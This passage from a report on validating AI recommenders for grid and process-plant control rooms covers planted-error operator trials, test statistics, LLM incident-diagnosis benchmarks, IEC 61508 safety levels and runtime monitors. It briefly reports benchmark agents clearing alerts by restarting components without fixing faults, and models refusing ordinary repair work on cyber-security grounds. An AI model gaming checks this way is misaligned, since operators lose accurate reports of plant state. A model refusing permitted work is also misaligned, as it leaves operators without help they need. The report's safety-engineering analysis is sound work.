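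The operator could note a preferred action during the two minutes the hypothetical grid recommender takes to compute its answer, which would avoid adding a delay while a line is overheating. A matching recommendation would then have some independent support, and the operator could compare a different one with the action already noted. The notes would also give the company a record of how often its operators are right without help.

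Showing operators the likely results of following a recommendation should make the advice easier to check. Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose a "What If" display that would do this for their plant, but they have not tested it. If the recommender and the display use the same model of the plant, an error in the model will make the wrong action look good on both. Using a separate model or a fresh set of measurements would catch more errors.

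A system can also present evidence without recommending anything. *ContextBuddy* does this for security alerts, showing analysts the evidence for and against each type of attack. Analysts then have no recommendation to follow blindly, although they can still rely too much on a one-sided selection of evidence. This approach seems best suited to diagnosis. An operator who must decide whether a strange pressure reading comes from a leak, a broken sensor or an attack could use a list of evidence for all three. A list of pros and cons for each option would be useless to an operator choosing among thousands of switch settings.

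Buçinca and colleagues propose explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. If most operators would relieve the overloaded line by redispatch, the screen could show why the recommender suggests opening the coupler instead. Such an explanation addresses the operator's idea and may teach the operator something. It could also lead the operator to abandon a better idea, so a company would need to test such explanations with wrong advice too.

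*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) suggests that experienced security analysts benefit from explanations they can manipulate, such as counterfactuals, though the study used simulated tasks and a fairly small group. It also recommends recording which explanations an analyst viewed before acting, as evidence of due diligence. Such a record would show only that the explanation was on the screen, because an analyst can open it and click "approve" a second later.

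*Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to reduce unjustified rejection of advice without an equal rise in over-reliance. In a control room, this could backfire. An operator may distrust a recommendation because it is wrong, and a supporting explanation could then persuade them to accept it.

The nuclear crew's habit of checking everything depended on training and rules, not on the screen's design. This habit may be the most practical model for other control rooms, although it takes staff and time. A grid operator could require one person to check the predicted loads and a second to confirm the positions of the switches on which a recommendation depends.

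### Testing explanations with planted errors

A company can test whether an explanation helps its own operators by planting wrong recommendations in a simulator. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, is a useful model. Each participant worked through 12 simulated emergencies: three with no AI support, three with information from the AI, and six with both information and recommendations. Each of those six included one recommendation about a blood transfusion and one about brain surgery. Of these 12 recommendations, nine were right and three were wrong.

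The experimenters placed the wrong recommendations in borderline cases so that the mistakes would look realistic. A test of the grid recommender should include such cases, along with some recommendations based on outdated switch positions and a few blatant errors that an operator must never follow. Results should be reported separately for each kind of error, since an average could hide that no operator caught the recommendations based on outdated switch positions.

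The share of wrong advice in a test also affects its result. If a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, participants may become more suspicious than they would be of a system that is wrong one time in ten. The test would then overestimate how many errors operators catch in real use. A lower error rate is more realistic but requires longer sessions or more participants.

Small trials can easily miss a real benefit. A trial needs about 97 wrong recommendations with explanations and 97 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share that operators reject, at the usual 5% significance level. If each operator sees three wrong recommendations, each group needs at least 33 operators, and more if some are consistently better than others at catching errors. Many control rooms don't have that many operators. Companies could combine their results with those of others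 that use the same recommender, or have each operator work both with and without explanations, as MAHALO did.

The test also needs some incidents without AI support, because the company has to know how often its operators are right when they decide alone. If they are right 70% of the time, as in the table, rejecting doubtful advice can help. If they are right only 40% of the time, rejecting advice helps only when the advice is probably wrong, and a better fallback for the operator may help more than a better explanation.

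## What testing can establish about rare incidents

A trial with planted errors measures how operators handle wrong advice, but not how often a recommender will give it. To find that out, a company has to validate the recommender, which means showing through tests that it meets the needs of its intended use in its intended conditions. Verification only shows that a system meets its written specification. Suppose the specification requires the recommender to suggest a switching action within two minutes whenever the grid model contains one. The recommender can pass verification and still fail validation because the grid model in the control room is an hour out of date. A benchmark score gives the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completed, but people usually choose those tasks for a different plant or for no particular plant.

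### From old records to live use

Companies can validate in stages, starting with a replay of past incidents. Engineers feed the recorded data to the system and compare its diagnosis with what investigators later established. The data include the gaps and delays of the real incident, unless someone has cleaned them since. But they show only what followed the action operators took, so engineers have to simulate any other action to judge it, as UCTE's investigators did after the 2006 disturbance. A replay can also be too easy for an LLM, which may have learned the answer in training, because UCTE's reports on that disturbance are public. Engineers can check for this by altering the case so that a different action becomes the right one.

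Simulation can supply thousands of incidents that the plant has never had and estimate the effect of every recommended action, but engineers can simulate only the faults they have thought of. A simulator that uses the recommender's grid model will repeat that model's errors, such as a wrong line impedance. A careless test can also reward the wrong behaviour. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, report that in an earlier benchmark for cloud software, a program that kept restarting components could clear the alert in 8 of 18 repair tasks without fixing the fault.

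In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect real controllers and protection relays to a simulated plant. These tests can expose slow responses and wrong settings. In 2006, for example, E.ON and RWE had set different limits for the same line, a mismatch that a simulation with a single limit for the whole line would miss. Real hardware runs in real time, so 3,000 tests of 15 minutes each would take a month of continuous running. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using virtual controllers to save time where the physical effects don't need modelling.

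The recommender can then run on live data beside the operators without showing them its advice. This test puts nobody at risk and shows how often the recommender raises false alarms, answers too late or works from old data. It can't show how operators would respond to the advice, and few incidents will occur during the test. If the operators relieve an overload by redispatch when the hidden advice was to open a coupler, the company again needs a simulation to judge which was better.

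In limited use, operators see the advice only for certain actions or in one part of the grid, perhaps with extra staff on shift. The company learns for the first time what happens when people act on the advice. But operators will refuse some of it, and nobody will see what the refused advice would have done. A year without harm may also be largely due to the extra staff, so it is weak evidence that the system is safe on a night shift without them.

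### How many tests a claim needs

If a recommender's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which this chance is 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. Showing with 95% confidence that the recommender fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about 4,750 tests if one fails. A grid with 20 serious overloads a year would take 150 years to produce 3,000, and some functional safety standards require even lower failure rates.

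The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but tests often share something that decides their outcome. An engineer can produce 3,000 tests by taking 100 simulated incidents and varying the load slightly 30 times in each. If the 30 variants always succeed or fail together, the company effectively has 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. Real incidents also cluster, since one storm can trip six lines in an hour and cut the same communications link each time. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) ran six LLMs through 48,000 simulated failure scenarios, but drew them from only two case studies. The scenarios were enough to identify 16 types of reasoning failure, but they can't establish how the models would perform on a third system.

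The tests must also be representative, meaning that each kind of incident is as common in them as it will be in future. Nobody knows these proportions for rare incidents, and an attacker will look for cases that the tests left out. Suppose 2% of future incidents are of a kind missing from the tests, and the recommender gets half of those wrong. It will fail in at least 1% of all incidents, ten times the limit that 3,000 tests without a failure seemed to establish.

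### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones, as in the earlier example of a plant that is faulty one hour in 1,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% does not solve the problem if incidents are also ten times rarer. Take a detector that examines the plant in one-minute windows, of which 1 in 10,000 holds an incident, or about one a week. It catches 99% of incidents (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of healthy windows. In a million windows:

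- 100 hold an incident, and the detector catches 99 of them;
- 999,900 are healthy, and the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms.

Only 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or 9%, are real. The other 1,000 or so amount to ten false alarms a week, which is tolerable if each takes two minutes to check but not if each requires sending a crew to a substation. If the false-alarm rate were cut to 0.01%, about half the alarms would be real.

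The false-alarm rate is much easier to establish than the sensitivity. A month of silent running covers about 43,000 windows and produces about 43 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate, though the alarms may come in clusters. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of incidents, the company needs about 300 incidents without a miss. At one incident a week, that takes almost six years. If a vendor claims 99% sensitivity for a new product, the figure probably comes from simulated incidents.

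### Scores on diagnosing failures

Most public benchmarks for diagnosing failures use cloud software, where a failure is easy to stage and harms nobody. The first scores were low. In January 2025, the best system on Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) correctly diagnosed 11.3% of the 335 failures. In *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability incidents.

The scores from 2026 are several times higher. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), Gopal and Krishnan cite the strongest published results on OpenRCA. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses recorded snapshots of ITBench's incidents. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), Fu, Drabla and colleagues had agents repair running applications and then checked whether the repairs lasted.

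| Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, cited by Gopal and Krishnan | Find the faulty component, the cause and the time of onset in recorded data | 34% to 47% on three systems (RCAFlow with DeepSeek-V3) |
| Artificial Analysis and IBM | Find every root cause in a snapshot, 59 tasks | 47% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Clark and colleagues | Diagnose and repair a live fault, 90 tasks | 61% (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) |
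| Fu and colleagues | Repair a live fault safely and durably, 20 tasks | 64% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The rows are not comparable because their tasks and scoring differ. The models in the first three rows have newer successors, which may do better. The result for GPT-6 Astra is recent but imprecise. It comes from three runs of each task, and the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way even if all 60 runs were independent.

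Knowledge of the site makes a large difference. Without its knowledge base, RCAFlow, which works from troubleshooting documents, falls to between 10% and 16% on the three OpenRCA systems. Gopal and Krishnan analysed their own system's failures on one deployment of an online market, used an LLM to write rules from them, and applied the rules to a second deployment. The share of cases the system got fully right rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. The two deployments had the same layout and the same types of fault, so the rules might help less at a plant that differs more. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, warn that engineers often assume the method with the best overall score is the one to use on their own system, where another may do better.

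The benchmarks also leave out much of the operator's problem. OpenRCA gives each system the half-hour in which the failure occurred, so the system doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong. Of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, only one fully covers cases where the right response is to change nothing, so scores from the others can't supply the false-alarm rate needed for the calculation above. The diagnoses may be unusually easy too. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that the faulty component shows the most prominent symptom in most cases in existing datasets, so simple correlation finds it. In the water-plant attacks that Fung and colleagues studied, the manipulated component was often far down the list.

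When Clark and colleagues made their tests more realistic by adding minor, unrelated faults in the background, every system's rate of correct diagnosis fell by 2 to 11 percentage points. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, even when they had found evidence of the real cause. Without the background faults, Claude Code fully resolved 60.8% of incidents taken from older benchmarks but only 28.2% of new kinds, such as disk errors. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figures were 57.8% and 15.4%. But there were only 13 incidents of new kinds, and Claude Code's score on them rose to 48.7% with the background faults, so the size of the gap between older and new kinds is very uncertain. Most live tests also stage one incident at a time, whereas *SRE-Marathon* (2026) describes a test of continuous operation with overlapping faults, which is closer to a real shift.

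An AI agent can reach the right answer on a poor basis. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that on OpenRCA 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, a large share of the correct identifications were ungrounded. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, repairs succeeded in 22% to 62% of cases where the initial diagnosis was wrong, partly because the agents kept trying until something worked. Power grid operators can't keep trying repairs until one works, because a single wrong attempt can trip a line, as it did in 2006.

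A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good repair. The agents that Fu and colleagues tested took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but 41% of those runs still failed. Some agents stopped before the service had recovered, and others went on to change something that had been working. Fu and colleagues also cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the incidents, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

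Power-grid tests are smaller. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, an LLM agent that proposes a repair, recalculates the power flows and tries again if problems remain. In one example, a line outage pushes the voltage too high at two buses, and the agent lowers generator settings until the calculation shows no violations. The agent was tested on 39 failures in model grids of 14, 30 and 57 buses. Even if it repaired all 39 and the cases were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be about 8%. A national grid is also far larger than these models.

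*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) reports a pilot in which LLM agents searched a 39-bus model for dangerous pairs of simultaneous failures. The agents differed in whether they found the worst pairs. They also differed in how many simulator runs they used to repeat checks and whether they backed their reports with evidence, which an assessor who scored only the final answers would miss.

### Where the evidence stops

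The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions within which the evidence about a system holds. For the coupler recommendation, it might require that only one line has tripped, that measurements near the substation are less than ten seconds old, and that total load is between 40% and 90% of the yearly peak. Limiting each condition separately is not enough, because a combination of conditions may be dangerous even when each is within its limit. Ten conditions with two values each, such as windy or calm, give 1,024 combinations, so 3,000 tests spread evenly would average fewer than three per combination. Engineers therefore have to concentrate on the combinations that are plausible and dangerous, and state which ones they left out.

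An out-of-range detector warns the operator or withholds advice when current conditions differ too much from those in the tests. Simple rules can check whether a measurement is missing or a second line has tripped. A trained detector may notice stranger combinations, but its limit is hard to set because incidents are unusual. If the limit is too strict, the recommender gives no advice in most real incidents, and if it is too loose, operators receive advice on cases that nobody has tested. An attacker who falsifies readings to look ordinary may get past any limit. Engineers can measure how often the detector withholds advice unnecessarily, but can measure its misses only on unusual cases they have thought of.

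Operators may also look at the system's stated confidence, which is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of recommendations made with 90% confidence turn out right. Good calibration overall can conceal poor calibration in rare conditions. Suppose a recommender always states 90%, and is right in 490 of 500 ordinary overloads and 50 of 100 overloads during storms. It is right in exactly 90% of the 600 cases, but wrong in half of those during storms. A company should check calibration separately for each kind of incident, although it will have too few cases to do this for the rarest kinds.

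### Drift and retesting

Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs because the plant or its data have changed since the model was trained. It can be gradual, as a pump wears, or sudden, when a new line goes into service. CISA and ASD's ACSC give statistical process control, which flags predictions outside their usual range, as an example of a way to detect it. Load predictions are fairly easy to monitor, because the company can compare each one with the measured load after the switching. Diagnoses are much harder to monitor. If their accuracy falls from 95% to 85% at a plant with 20 incidents a year, the expected number of errors rises from one to three a year, but there is still an 18% chance of seeing no more than one. Replaying the same old incidents every month would reveal changes in the software but not in the plant, because the data were recorded before the plant changed.

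After a change, the company has to work out which evidence no longer applies:

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New line or protection settings | Predictions and advice for the affected area | Simulation, hardware tests and a period of silent running |
| New or recalibrated sensor | Results that depend on its readings, including out-of-range checks | Replay and simulation with the new readings |
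| Retrained model | Accuracy, calibration and faithfulness of explanations | All replays and simulations, with some incidents that developers have never seen, then silent running |
| New LLM version or new instructions to the LLM | The same, and how much its answers vary | The same, with several runs of each incident |
| New screen or type of explanation | How operators respond to right and wrong advice | Operator trials |
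| No more human approval | Any claim that operators will stop bad advice | The safety argument as a whole, and the tests it then needs |

If developers fix the failures from one set of tests and run the same set again, a perfect score may show only that they fixed those failures. The company therefore needs to reserve some incidents for testing and keep them out of development. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to keep refining models with new data, which can reduce drift, but earlier test results may not apply to the refined model. A few large updates a year may be easier to validate than a small one every week.

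A supplier can also change an LLM on its own servers without telling customers. A contract can require a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and a company that runs the model on its own machines can control the version itself. Asking the model the same questions every day would catch a large change but could easily miss one that affects only rare incidents.

Models could also suddenly refuse more requests if a supplier makes its safety filters stricter. Fu and colleagues found that models occasionally refused ordinary repair work on cyber-security grounds. Repeating the request usually worked, but an operator with 15 minutes may not have time to do so.

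### When an LLM gives different answers to one question

An LLM's answers can vary even when the model and the plant have not changed. A score of 80% could mean that the model is always right on 80% of incidents and always wrong on the rest, or that it is right 80% of the time on every incident. Asking three times and taking the majority answer does not help a model that is always wrong on the same incidents. If the errors are random and independent, the majority answer is right about 90% of the time. All three answers would be correct only 51% of the time, so operators would often have to spend time resolving a disagreement, though the disagreement is also a useful warning.

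Test reports should give the number of right answers for each incident as well as the average. The tests should include changes of wording, since one operator may write "pump 3 tripped" and another "P3 out". Repeated runs do not make up for a shortage of incidents. If a company tests an LLM on 150 incidents 20 times each and all 3,000 answers are right, the upper bound on the share of incidents that the LLM gets wrong is still about 2%, because the sample size is the 150 incidents, not the 3,000 runs.

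### Whether proven accuracy makes explanation unnecessary

If thorough tests have shown that a system is accurate, it may not need to be explainable. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it helped patients. Theories about how treatments work have often misled doctors, so London considers proof of accuracy more important than an explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient, and that medicine should rely on rigorous validation instead.

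This argument is strong for common incidents inside the operating envelope. If the recommender's load predictions were within two percentage points in 3,000 varied cases of a single line tripping, that record is a better reason to open the coupler than any attribution.

Testing provides much weaker evidence about incidents absent from the test set, much as a drug trial provides weaker evidence about patients unlike those who took part. The next serious incident on a grid may combine failures that no test included, and an attacker may have chosen that combination because it was untested. High test accuracy is then little evidence that the AI's recommendation for that incident is right. In tests by Clark and colleagues, scores on new kinds of failure were low. Those scores are uncertain, but they suggest that accuracy can be much lower on new kinds of failure than on familiar ones.

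An explanation can't be assumed to replace the missing tests, because engineers test the faithfulness of explanations on known incidents too. When advice falls outside the tested range, its explanation is as untested as the advice.

Knowledge of how the physical system works can apply beyond the tested cases. Doctors often lack such knowledge, which is a large part of why London's argument works in medicine, but power engineers have much more of it. The laws that determine how power divides among lines also hold in untested grid states, so a load calculation for such a state deserves some trust if its switch positions and impedances are right. This favours recommenders that calculate an action's consequences in a way that others can check, but gives little support to attributions, which describe only the model.

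Explanations can still expose a gap in a diagnosis. In one test by Clark and colleagues, a simulated disk fault caused occasional errors when software tried to read data. Two agents, each tested three times, blamed the application every time and never proposed checking the disk. An engineer who saw a list of what the agents had examined could notice that the disk was missing, even without knowing the right diagnosis.

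Suppose a second line trips while the operator is deciding whether to open the coupler. The recommender still predicts 94%, but its tests covered only single trips. If the explanation on the screen is that two lines further north have spare capacity, that may have been true only before the second trip. The operator needs a separate load calculation that includes both trips. If there is no time for one, the operator should follow the existing emergency procedure instead of the recommendation.

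## Functional safety standards and machine learning

An operator who rejects an AI recommendation and follows the emergency procedure instead relies on alarms, relays and shutdown systems that engineers assessed long before the incident. In process plants, much of that assessment follows IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, or standards derived from it. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly.

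### From hazard to safety integrity level

IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, where harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. It defines a safety function as one that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, includes the same definitions. India's standards body republished that report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024).

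A chemical reactor that can overheat may have a safety function that shuts off the feed when the temperature passes a limit. If the ordinary controls fail to keep the temperature in range once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a dangerous overheating no more than once in 2,000 years, the shutdown has to reduce the risk by a factor of 200. It may therefore fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, a probability of 0.005.

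IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The reactor needs a SIL 2 shutdown. These SIL bands apply to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. For functions it needs more often or continuously, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 allows fewer than one in 100 million.

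A SIL describes a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. The standard gives no final SIL for part of a function, according to a note in a draft of the next edition that the British standards body, BSI, released for comment. A vendor who advertises a "SIL 2 recommender" therefore leaves out most of what a SIL covers.

### Why the arithmetic stops at the hardware

A random hardware failure happens when a component wears out or breaks at a moment nobody can predict. Engineers can estimate how often this happens from records of similar components. The worst failures are dangerous and undetected, such as a relay that has stuck closed, because they stay hidden until someone tests the relay or the plant needs it. For a single component, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

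λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T is the time between tests. If the relay worked at its last test, the chance that it has failed t hours later is about λ × t. This rises from zero to λ × T just before the next test, so the average is half of that.

With one such failure per million hours and a test every year, the result is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. That is in the SIL 2 band and low enough for the reactor, which would overheat dangerously about once in 2,300 years. The approximation is accurate only when λ × T is far below 1, and it assumes that every test finds every hidden failure.

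A systematic failure follows from a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents can remove it. If a programmer enters a limit of 350 degrees instead of 250, every copy of the program will fail whenever the temperature settles between the two.

A learned model's errors are systematic in this sense. Suppose the company replaces the fixed limit with a trained model that decides when to shut down, and the model misreads slow overheating, which accounts for 1 in 50 demands. It will fail in 2% of demands even on perfect hardware, which is four times the permitted rate. The formula still gives 0.0044, because none of its terms has anything to do with the model's mistakes:

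- The rate λ counts failures per hour, but a model doesn't wear out. How often it errs depends on which situations arise.
- Testing every month instead of every year cuts the hardware figure to about 0.0004, because technicians find a stuck relay sooner. The model can pass the same test every month and still misread slow overheating.
- A second relay that can shut down the reactor alone cuts the hardware figure to about 0.00003 if the two fail independently. A second copy of the model will misread the same cases.

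Engineers can make redundant models less alike by using separate teams, training data and labelling rules, as TR 5469 suggests. But if all the training data comes from the same plant's records, every model's data may lack the same kind of incident, and comparing the models' answers will not reveal the gap.

The company could estimate the 2% by testing, but the estimate would hold only for the mix of situations in the tests.

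### The standard's demands on software

IEC 61508 doesn't calculate a failure rate for faults in ordinary software either. Its Part 3 instead prescribes techniques for avoiding and controlling them, and applies these more strictly at higher levels. The resulting grade is called systematic capability. It expresses how much confidence the development process gives that a component is fit for a function of a given SIL. Machine learning fits several of the prescribed techniques badly:

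| What the standard wants | What machine-learning teams usually do | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements, each traced to the design and to tests | Choose training data and a score to optimise | Much of the behaviour has no written requirement behind it |
| A design that reviewers can follow | Let training set the model's numbers, sometimes millions of them | Reviewers can read the code that runs the model, but not what it learned |
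| A safeguard for each risk that engineers can test separately | Add training examples of that risk | The new examples can change how the model handles other risks |
| Tests that cover the structure of the program | Test on a sample of inputs | Running all the code exercises little of the learned behaviour |
| Renewed checks on the parts that a change affects | Retrain the model | Retraining can change the numbers everywhere, so no part is clearly unaffected |
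| Certified or well-proven development tools | Train with general-purpose software | A certificate may cover the software that runs the model, but not the software that trained it |

The coverage mismatch is the easiest to overlook, because code coverage can be high after very little testing. An ordinary diagnostic program might have one branch for a tripped pump and another for a blocked filter, so testing only one fault leaves coverage incomplete. A typical neural network does the same multiplications for both faults. One test can therefore execute every line of its code, giving 100% coverage, and the tester will still know almost nothing about how the network handles the other fault.

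Traceability fails between the requirement and the trained network. "Relieve the overload without creating another" is a good requirement for the grid recommender, and an engineer can write tests for it, but nobody can point to the part of the network that implements "without creating another". TR 5469 gives the example of a car that must detect every pedestrian. There, even the requirement is hard to complete, because someone has to think of including a person in a wheelchair.

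These problems affect some AI systems more than others. Many of the standard's techniques, such as simulation, failure analysis and version control, apply to AI with little change. Engineers can follow the ordinary development process for a simple model whose parameters they set by hand. Much the same is true of a grid optimiser that searches by calculation.

According to TR 5469, a learned model whose behaviour people could explain completely would qualify for the same treatment as conventional software. Engineers can also extract a rule from a model and program it conventionally. Heat maps of a network's internal activity give only a partial explanation. They can help a reviewer find a fault, but they can't justify a claim of safe behaviour on their own, because something unexplained in another layer may overturn that claim. An attribution on an operator's screen covers even less of the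 model, so it shouldn't count towards a SIL.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers an example of a scheme that sorts AI by where people use it and by how well engineers can assure it. The control-room examples here are illustrations:

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Control-room example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions | An agent that shuts down the reactor |
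| A2 | Inside such a system, without automatic decisions | A diagnosis on which a safety function relies |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that helps to write automatic shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function without automatic decisions | A tool that helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A recommender whose bad advice makes the shutdown system act more often |
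| D | Outside, and separated so that it has no effect | A program on an isolated computer that drafts shift reports |

The technology classes run from I to III. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are insufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For class III, nobody yet knows of methods that would do so. One product can contain several classes, since the code libraries under a neural network may be class I while the network itself is class II or III.

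The recommender's usage level depends on the plant where it is used. If the operator's response is part of a safety function and relies on the recommender's diagnosis, the level is A2. If separate equipment provides the protection, level C fits better, because TR 5469's example for that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system. Level D is hard to defend for any recommender, because the tool is meant to change what operators do to the plant.

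The class depends on how the recommender works. An optimiser that calculates power flows is a candidate for class I, and a trained model with a narrow, well-tested task might reach class II. An LLM that reads free text and proposes actions looks closest to class III, although a vendor might argue for class II if the LLM had to choose from a short list of actions. The scheme has no accepted route for class III at levels A1 to C. A class III LLM that can increase the demands on a shutdown system would therefore have no accepted route, even if it only gives advice. Levels A1 to C also allow learning only before use, so the scheme does not cover a recommender that keeps learning during a shift.

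TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no binding requirements. An assessor can use its scheme to ask better questions, but cannot reject a recommender only because it does not follow the scheme.

### The new editions

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and contains little guidance on AI. Part 3 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as a software architecture technique and does not recommend it for SIL 2, 3 or 4. A developer who uses it at those levels has to justify the choice to the assessor. The entry concerns AI that helps a system correct faults while running, so it does not ban learned models in general or provide a method for approving them. According to TR 5469, the entry is under review.

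The final vote on Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 is due to end on 13 November 2026, according to IEC, and the software part reached the final approval stage in June. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, predicts in *Standards Development* that the edition will be published in early 2027.

The new edition will clarify how the standard applies to AI, but may leave most of the detail to other documents. In BSI's draft of Part 1, the standard applies directly to class I software, and to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft has no equivalent provision for class III. It allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs, so a vendor could truthfully claim SIL 2 for a computer even if nobody had assessed the model running on it. BSI's draft of Part 3 is unclear about classes II and III, and the final text may differ from both drafts.

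The TS 22440 series has three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard AI, and for AI that helps develop safety functions. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples. The series will also cover how security threats can affect the safety of AI.

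ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is still in development. The comment period for a draft of Part 3 ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. If the new IEC 61508 is published first and keeps its draft wording, developers of class II systems will have to wait for the requirements they are supposed to apply.

### The "advice only" argument

A vendor may object that none of this concerns a recommender. The argument is short:

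1. Advice does not act on the plant.
2. A person decides whether to follow it.
3. The recommender therefore needs no integrity claim.

If a recommender has no connection to a valve or a breaker, a software fault can't open the breaker in milliseconds, before anyone has read the screen. This is a real protection, but an operator who follows wrong advice opens the same breaker, with the same result. In BSI's draft of IEC 61508 Part 1, a person can form part of a safety-related system, and BSI's draft of Part 3 counts human-computer interface functions as safety-related software if they belong to such a system. A screen that tells the operator when to shut down a reactor can therefore be part of the safety function, even though the operator presses the button.

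**A person decides.** This is also true, but it reduces risk only if the person rejects wrong advice. An operator who rejects 60% of wrong advice reduces the resulting harm by a factor of 2.5 at most. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a factor of at least ten, so the operator would have to reject at least 90% to match it. In the experiment with written explanations described earlier, people overrode about 40%. The participants were not control-room operators, who may do better, but a company that relies on a higher figure has to measure it.

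People can also make a good system less safe. TR 5469 describes a driver who takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious, unaware of black ice on the road. An explanation as simple as "ice detected" might have prevented the takeover. The explanation would not have helped if the car had been wrong about the ice and the driver had believed it.

Even if both premises hold, the recommender needs an integrity claim if the plant's safety calculation relies on it, which may be the case without anyone having noticed. The reactor's shutdown system was good enough for one demand in ten years. Suppose operators follow bad advice often enough to raise that to one demand a year. The shutdown system's failure probability is still 0.0044, but the reactor now dangerously overheats about once in 230 years instead of once in 2,300. The company's assumption of one demand in ten years therefore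 depended on the quality of the advice.

Reliance on the recommender is more direct if the company counts it as a safeguard. The company might argue that operators with AI support will prevent most overheating, and so buy a cheaper shutdown system. The recommender then needs evidence of integrity like any other safeguard, and failing to make a recommendation when one is needed becomes a dangerous failure.

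The argument can succeed if the company gives the recommender no credit for reducing risk, shows that the protection works independently of it, and designs that protection for the highest plausible number of demands that bad advice could cause. With a failure probability of 0.0004, the shutdown system would meet the target of once in 2,000 years even at one demand a year. The recommender would then need no SIL, but it would still need a claim about how many demands it causes, and someone would have to count those demands.

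The grid operator can't use this version as easily, because the protection on the line at 118% is not a backup for the supply. Loss of supply also counts as harm under the standard only if it injures people or damages property or the environment. However, BSI's draft of Part 1 allows companies to apply the standard where a failure would have serious economic consequences. A grid operator could use the method to work out how often it can tolerate a blackout, and might then find that it has been relying on a human operator's judgement for most of the risk reduction.

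### Runtime monitors, independent protection and fallback

If nobody can show that a learned model is dependable enough, engineers can limit the effects of its errors. A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks an AI output against fixed limits before anyone uses it. TR 5469 describes systems that switch to a conventional backup when a monitor detects a problem, and others that confine the AI to a safe range of outputs, sometimes called a safety cage.

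The recommender in the simulated formaldehyde plant, which had a mixed effect on operators, shows how a cage can work. Mietkiewicz and colleagues combined a dynamic influence diagram with reinforcement learning. The diagram is a network of causes, probabilities and possible actions that follows the plant over time. It draws on experts' knowledge, and people can inspect it. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from repeated trials, to make the advice more precise. The recommender used a learned value only if it fell within the range given by the influence diagram.

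If the diagram recommends a cooling-water flow of 20 to 30 cubic metres an hour, a learned value of 26 passes. A learned value of 45 is rejected, but the operator can still work with the range. The company therefore has to show that every flow from 20 to 30 is acceptable whenever the diagram gives that range, and no longer has to show that the learned model is always right. Engineers can test the ends of the range and several points between them in a simulator. They can also explain the range without having to explain the learned model.

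The width of the range is a compromise. If it is 24 to 25, the learned model can add almost nothing, but if it is 5 to 60, almost any mistake will pass.

A coupler is either open or closed, so a monitor for the grid recommender can't check a range of settings. It can check the consequences instead, by running a separate load calculation and withholding the recommendation unless:

- every line stays below its limit after the switching;
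- the grid would survive the loss of one more element;
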